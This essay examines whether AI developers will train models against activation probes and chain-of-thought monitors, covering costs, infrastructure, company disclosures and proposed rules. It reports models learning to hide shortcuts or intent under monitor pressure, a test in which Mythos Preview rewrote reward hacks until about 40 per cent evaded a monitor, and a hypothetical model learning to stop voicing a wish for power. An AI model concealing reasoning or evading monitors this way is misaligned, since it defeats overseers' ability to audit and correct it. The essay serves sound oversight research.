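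A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* makes a similar forecast from the way companies have treated written reasoning. By the commenter's account, Anthropic at first optimised against the chain of thought, and it took a paper from OpenAI to establish that this causes concealment. OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment, which trains models to reason about written safety rules, without having shown that it avoids the problem. The commenter expects that if a detector that reads internal states seemed to solve reward hacking, a company would train on it even without a second detector it trusted to check the result.

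### Savings and production probes

One reason to expect adoption is cost. Prasad and colleagues' probes graded corrections at about one-ninetieth of what a stronger model with web search would have cost, not counting the labels. Another reason is that probes are already used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work on probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

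Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of serving it. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8 per cent of requests with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash led to fewer errors than using either alone, although the error bars were wide.

Google uses these probes to read what users type and block requests, not to train Gemini. Training therefore gives Gemini no incentive to evade them, although attackers have one. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence. A policy in reinforcement learning also adapts to whatever lowers its reward, so success in production is weak evidence that a probe would keep working if it were used in training.

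They also found that probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones. Suppose 20 tokens of a prompt each score 10 and the rest score 0. A probe that averages over tokens gives a 200-token prompt a score of 1 and a 20,000-token prompt a score of 0.01, though both contain the same harmful request. One of the new designs uses the highest token score instead, which is 10 in both cases. Training probes on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Developers who wanted to reward AI agents for honesty over long tasks would face the same problem, and solving it would use up some of the savings.

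A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that companies could manage the engineering because probes resemble standard reward models. But reward models stay fixed while the policy trains, so the resemblance is stronger evidence that companies could manage probes on a frozen copy of the model than probes on the live policy.

Investors are also funding interpretability, and Goodfire announced its Series B funding round in February 2026. A commenter could not see how investors expected Goodfire to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits unless it helped frontier companies train their models. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies interpretability, doubted that this was the main plan, because there are only about five such companies. Each would have to adapt any method to its own systems and models, and could then continue without Goodfire. Nanda did not expect any of them to pay more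 than about $25 million.

Nanda thought companies that fine-tune open models would make better customers, because there are more of them and they are less sophisticated and have more specialised needs. If that is right, the companies least able to check for concealment may be the first to adopt the practice under commercial pressure. A norm among a few frontier developers would not apply to them.

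The pressure also depends on the alternatives. In two of the environments that Wong and colleagues tested, a judge that read only text did at least as well as a probe. A company that can get a similar reward from text has little commercial reason to risk its internal detectors.

### The dispute over infrastructure

Nanda would be very surprised if frontier training used internal states in the near future. Companies have optimised their training systems so heavily that changing them would be a "massive pain", and Nanda thinks they would do it only for major gains and with serious political will. A commenter asked why it would be hard, since a developer could run the model, apply the probe to its activations and add the score to the reward.

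Developers can read a model's activations during training in two main ways. They can read them while the model writes its answers, which means changing the software that generates the answers, or they can run the finished answers through the model again and read the activations then. Nanda considers the second way easier but says it adds significant overhead.

As a common rule of thumb, a model with $N$ weights uses about $2N$ arithmetic operations to process a token and about $6N$ to train on it. Writing an answer and then learning from it takes about $8N$ per token, so a second reading for the probe adds $2N$, or 25 per cent. If only a tenth of the training tasks used the probe, the overhead would be about 2.5 per cent. The extra time could be smaller still, because a model can read all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one by one.

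The commenter estimated that the change would take "at most a few days" and would be unlikely to break anything else, because a probe needs hardly any memory or computation. Post-training already combines many kinds of task and feedback, and the commenter thought companies were short of feedback. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be "only fairly annoying", but expected companies to resist added complexity because failures in a large training run are so expensive.

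The commenter seems to be right about rewards. By April 2026, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview with a section on monitoring activations at large scale in reinforcement learning transcripts. A company that can do this already has most of what it needs to score training answers from their activations.

Other methods are harder to implement. Nanda describes refitting a probe in the middle of a training run as a complex, non-standard operation, although the commenter thought this manageable too. Sending gradients through a probe would change the training step itself. Inconvenience may therefore deter companies most from the methods that put the most pressure on a model's representations, but it would do little to stop them from adding a probe penalty to the reward.

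### What the developers have disclosed

Of the three leading American developers, only Anthropic appears to have published a position on training against activations. In its April 2026 alignment risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic writes that it does not train against any monitoring of activations or chains of thought, with two exceptions. It had filtered some fine-tuning data from earlier models with tools that could read the chain of thought, and a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Both exceptions concern written reasoning, not activations. Anthropic does not promise in the update to continue this practice.

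Anthropic acts on what its monitors find, but its procedure limits how much each fix depends on the monitor. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small, fixed test that recreates it and try out fixes on that test. The training data for the fix come from a third source, separate from both the test and the audit or monitor. Anthropic reports that it has left some problems unfixed, such as whistleblowing, because it has not traced their causes well enough. This is some evidence that a company under heavy competition will leave known problems in place to keep its tests independent.

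The same document reports a test of how well one of these monitors holds up when a model tries to evade it. Anthropic uses the monitor to review training episodes. In a set of realistic reward hacks, it caught about 90 per cent often enough to rate them as severe. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite hacks that the monitor reliably detected. After one attempt, every hack still counted as severe. After up to ten rounds of five variants each, with the model able to read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40 per cent of the hacks no longer counted as severe.

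Anthropic calls the longer test unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train against this monitor. If competition led Anthropic to train against it, the longer test would become the more relevant one. A policy in training would not normally see the monitor's reasoning, but it would get far more than 50 attempts.

In 2025, Anthropic used interpretability tools to assess a model before release for the first time, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*. OpenAI lists safety training, behavioural testing, code review by AI agents and chain-of-thought monitoring among its layers of defence, none of which depends on reading activations. It does not appear to have said whether it trains on internal states. Google DeepMind has described its production probes but does not appear to have published a policy on using probes in training. Nanda wrote that he was "already pretty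 interested in this topic" and saw natural safety applications, which shows research interest at Google DeepMind but does not show that it uses the practice in Gemini.

None of the three companies appears to have disclosed an accident in which activations influenced a reward. Such an accident is less likely than one involving written reasoning, because reward code usually receives text, while someone has to save activations deliberately. Indirect accidents are more likely. For example, a filter might use a probe's score to select training data, or reviewers might see a deception alarm while comparing answers.

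### How the norm on written reasoning has held

Written reasoning gives the best available test of whether a norm like this survives competition. In March 2025, OpenAI's researchers advised companies against putting strong optimisation pressure on models' written reasoning. In a passage that Zvi quotes, they also hoped that later research would find a way to optimise it without teaching models to hide their intent.

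None of the three developers appears to have abandoned the norm openly, but all have broken it by accident. Google did so in the small training run that made a model hide its shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents at Anthropic. The company seems to have had no clear policy on whether to avoid such training when it trained Claude Opus 4. Later, an error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. The larger error that affected Mythos Preview had also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing.

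Anthropic has since found more. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gives the estimates in the second column below. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had suggested checking 100 random inputs to the reward code. The last column shows the chance that such a sample would have included at least one episode with exposed reasoning.

| Model | Training episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance of finding one in 100 |
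|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The check would almost certainly have caught the error in Mythos Preview but would probably have missed the one in Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits it more than once believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, then found others. In April it did not know whether the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. By August, according to Zvi, Anthropic believed the error had made that model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

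The argument from competition does not seem to explain these breaches, because exposing the reasoning gave Anthropic no obvious advantage. Redwood Research guesses that many teams were building training tasks separately and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that noticing the problem in the 4.6 models would have taken a few hours of one person's time, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Anthropic also relied little on written reasoning in its safety claims, so protecting it was not a top priority. Competition may still have contributed by making everyone hurry, but a company that wanted to keep the norm could have done so with little work.

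In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had also seen the chain of thought. It had searched earlier training runs with an automated system it built to detect this. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the trajectories (complete attempts at a task). OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done much harm, because it had no easily measured effect on the grades and its monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

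Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern that the news had caused. But the review also describes a case the evidence can't exclude, in which the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected trajectories and the grader marks it down only there. The model could then learn to stop mentioning the wish while its monitorability score stayed the same. Only 15 trajectories in a million would be involved (the review gives ten times that figure, apparently through an arithmetic slip), but in a large enough run they might still teach the model not to mention it.

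To judge this risk, an outsider would need to know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done. The company left that out of its disclosure because it is commercially sensitive. Competition therefore made the disclosure less informative, although it had not caused the accident.

A company can also follow the norm and still lose some of what the norm is meant to protect. Redwood Research considers it plausible that two other causes matter more than the accidents: training on final answers can change the reasoning that precedes them, and new models can inherit uninformative reasoning when they learn from the outputs of older ones. A ban on training against activations could fail similarly, since deception probes have also lost accuracy after ordinary reinforcement learning.

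Agreement was also easier to win on written reasoning. Nanda notes that anyone can read a chain of thought and see why it is useful. Internal readings have only recently begun to matter in audits, so a company would find it harder to see what it would lose by training on activations than by training on text.

### From a forecast to advice

Even if some developer will probably train on internal states, that doesn't make the practice wise or mean that other developers would have to copy it. They would face strong pressure to do so only if the gain were large. A company that spoiled its own lie detector by training this way would also lose a tool it needs. But much of the harm from a badly audited model could fall on outsiders, so the company has less reason than society to avoid that risk.

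The forecast does bear on whether to do research, but research can also make adoption more likely. Let $p_0$ be the chance that developers adopt the practice if nobody publishes good methods, and $p_1$ the chance if somebody does. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the harm that adoption would do in each case. Publishing reduces the expected harm if

$$p_1 h_1 < p_0 h_0.$$

If publishing raised the chance of adoption from 80 to 90 per cent, better methods would have to reduce the harm from adoption by more than 11 per cent for publishing to be worthwhile, and by more than 67 per cent if it raised the chance from 10 to 30 per cent. This assumes that adoption does harm on balance. If good methods made it beneficial, wider adoption would be welcome.

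The competitive argument is therefore strongest if adoption is almost certain anyway. Nanda's defense of research relies on nearly the opposite forecast, that frontier companies are unlikely to use the method soon, so studying it carries little immediate danger. Supporters can't rely fully on both forecasts. If adoption is close, research can do little to speed it up, but researchers have little time to improve the method. If adoption is far off, they have time to learn, but companies might decide to use the method if it turns out to work well.

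Research that measures the danger of training on internal states is easier to defend than research that improves the method. Showing when a held-out detector fails helps companies decide whether to use the method and helps critics argue against it. A more efficient probe, or a simpler way to attach one to a training system, mostly helps companies that have already decided to use it. Some work does both. Kramár and colleagues offer their experience as a case study for other developers who want to block misuse, but their advice would also help a company build a probe for training.

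Goodfire makes a version of the competitive argument about AI as a whole. It says that others seem to be racing towards superintelligence, which it does not want to build, and that it is therefore trying to speed up work on alignment methods that could scale. Even so, it has not recommended using models' internal states in frontier training immediately.

### Rules, disclosure and the burden of proof

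A rule against training on internal states would need to define carefully what it covers. A rule covering every reward computed from activations would forbid ordinary reward models, while one covering only probe scores added directly to the reward would permit Cundy and Gleave's labelling scheme and a deception alarm for reviewers. Anthropic lists its filtering of training data as an exception to its policy, which suggests that it counts screening as training against a monitor. But it lets staff repair a faulty task that a monitor has revealed.

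One workable rule would name the properties that auditors most need to read, such as deception and awareness of being tested. It would forbid any loss, reward, label or filter that depends on reading those properties from inside the model being trained or a copy of it. Developers could still use probes to train for other things, such as tidier code, but reward hacking would remain a difficult case.

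Companies would also have to check that their own teams obeyed the rule. For written reasoning, Redwood Research suggests changing the chain of thought but not the rest of a transcript, then seeing whether the reward changes. Developers could run a similar test for activations by scoring the same text twice, once with the policy's activations and once with another model's. If the reward depended only on the text, the two scores would match. This test would miss a probe that had influenced the training data earlier, so the company would also need records of how it chose and labelled those data.

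A duty to disclose would leave companies free to use the method but let others judge the result. Companies would have to report which property the probe read, from which model, whether its score entered the loss, the reward or the data, how often they refitted the probe and how many episodes it affected. They would also have to give separate figures for each model. Anthropic's April document gave a figure of 8 per cent for one model and said the same error had affected two others. Redwood Research later wrote that the rate was 8 per cent for all three, but Anthropic's August estimate for Opus 4.6, one of the three, was 0.2 per cent.

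Some of this information would be commercially sensitive, as the scale of OpenAI's training was. An outside reviewer could see it in confidence and publish only a judgement. METR has already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage, and Redwood Research saw OpenAI's account of the grading error before publication and persuaded the company to add missing details. Both arrangements depended on the companies' consent. Unlike a ban, disclosure could also spread the practice, because news that one company had successfully trained on internal states would encourage others to try.

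The commenter who expects companies to adopt useful methods by default wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers would have to show that a method does not cause concealment before using it. Nanda, by contrast, thinks evidence of concealment would not be enough to rule out a technique. Critics would also have to show either that the technique fails at its purpose and merely breaks the tests, or that the interpretability tools it breaks are useful and important.

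If developers carried the burden of proof, they would need a detector that had played no part in training and a set of known lies from the trained model. If the detector caught all of 59 randomly chosen lies, they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of such lies. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 299 lies. Those numbers are small, but the lies have to resemble the ones the model would tell after training. If it has learned to lie in ways that neither reviewers nor detectors recognise, developers can't collect those lies for the test.
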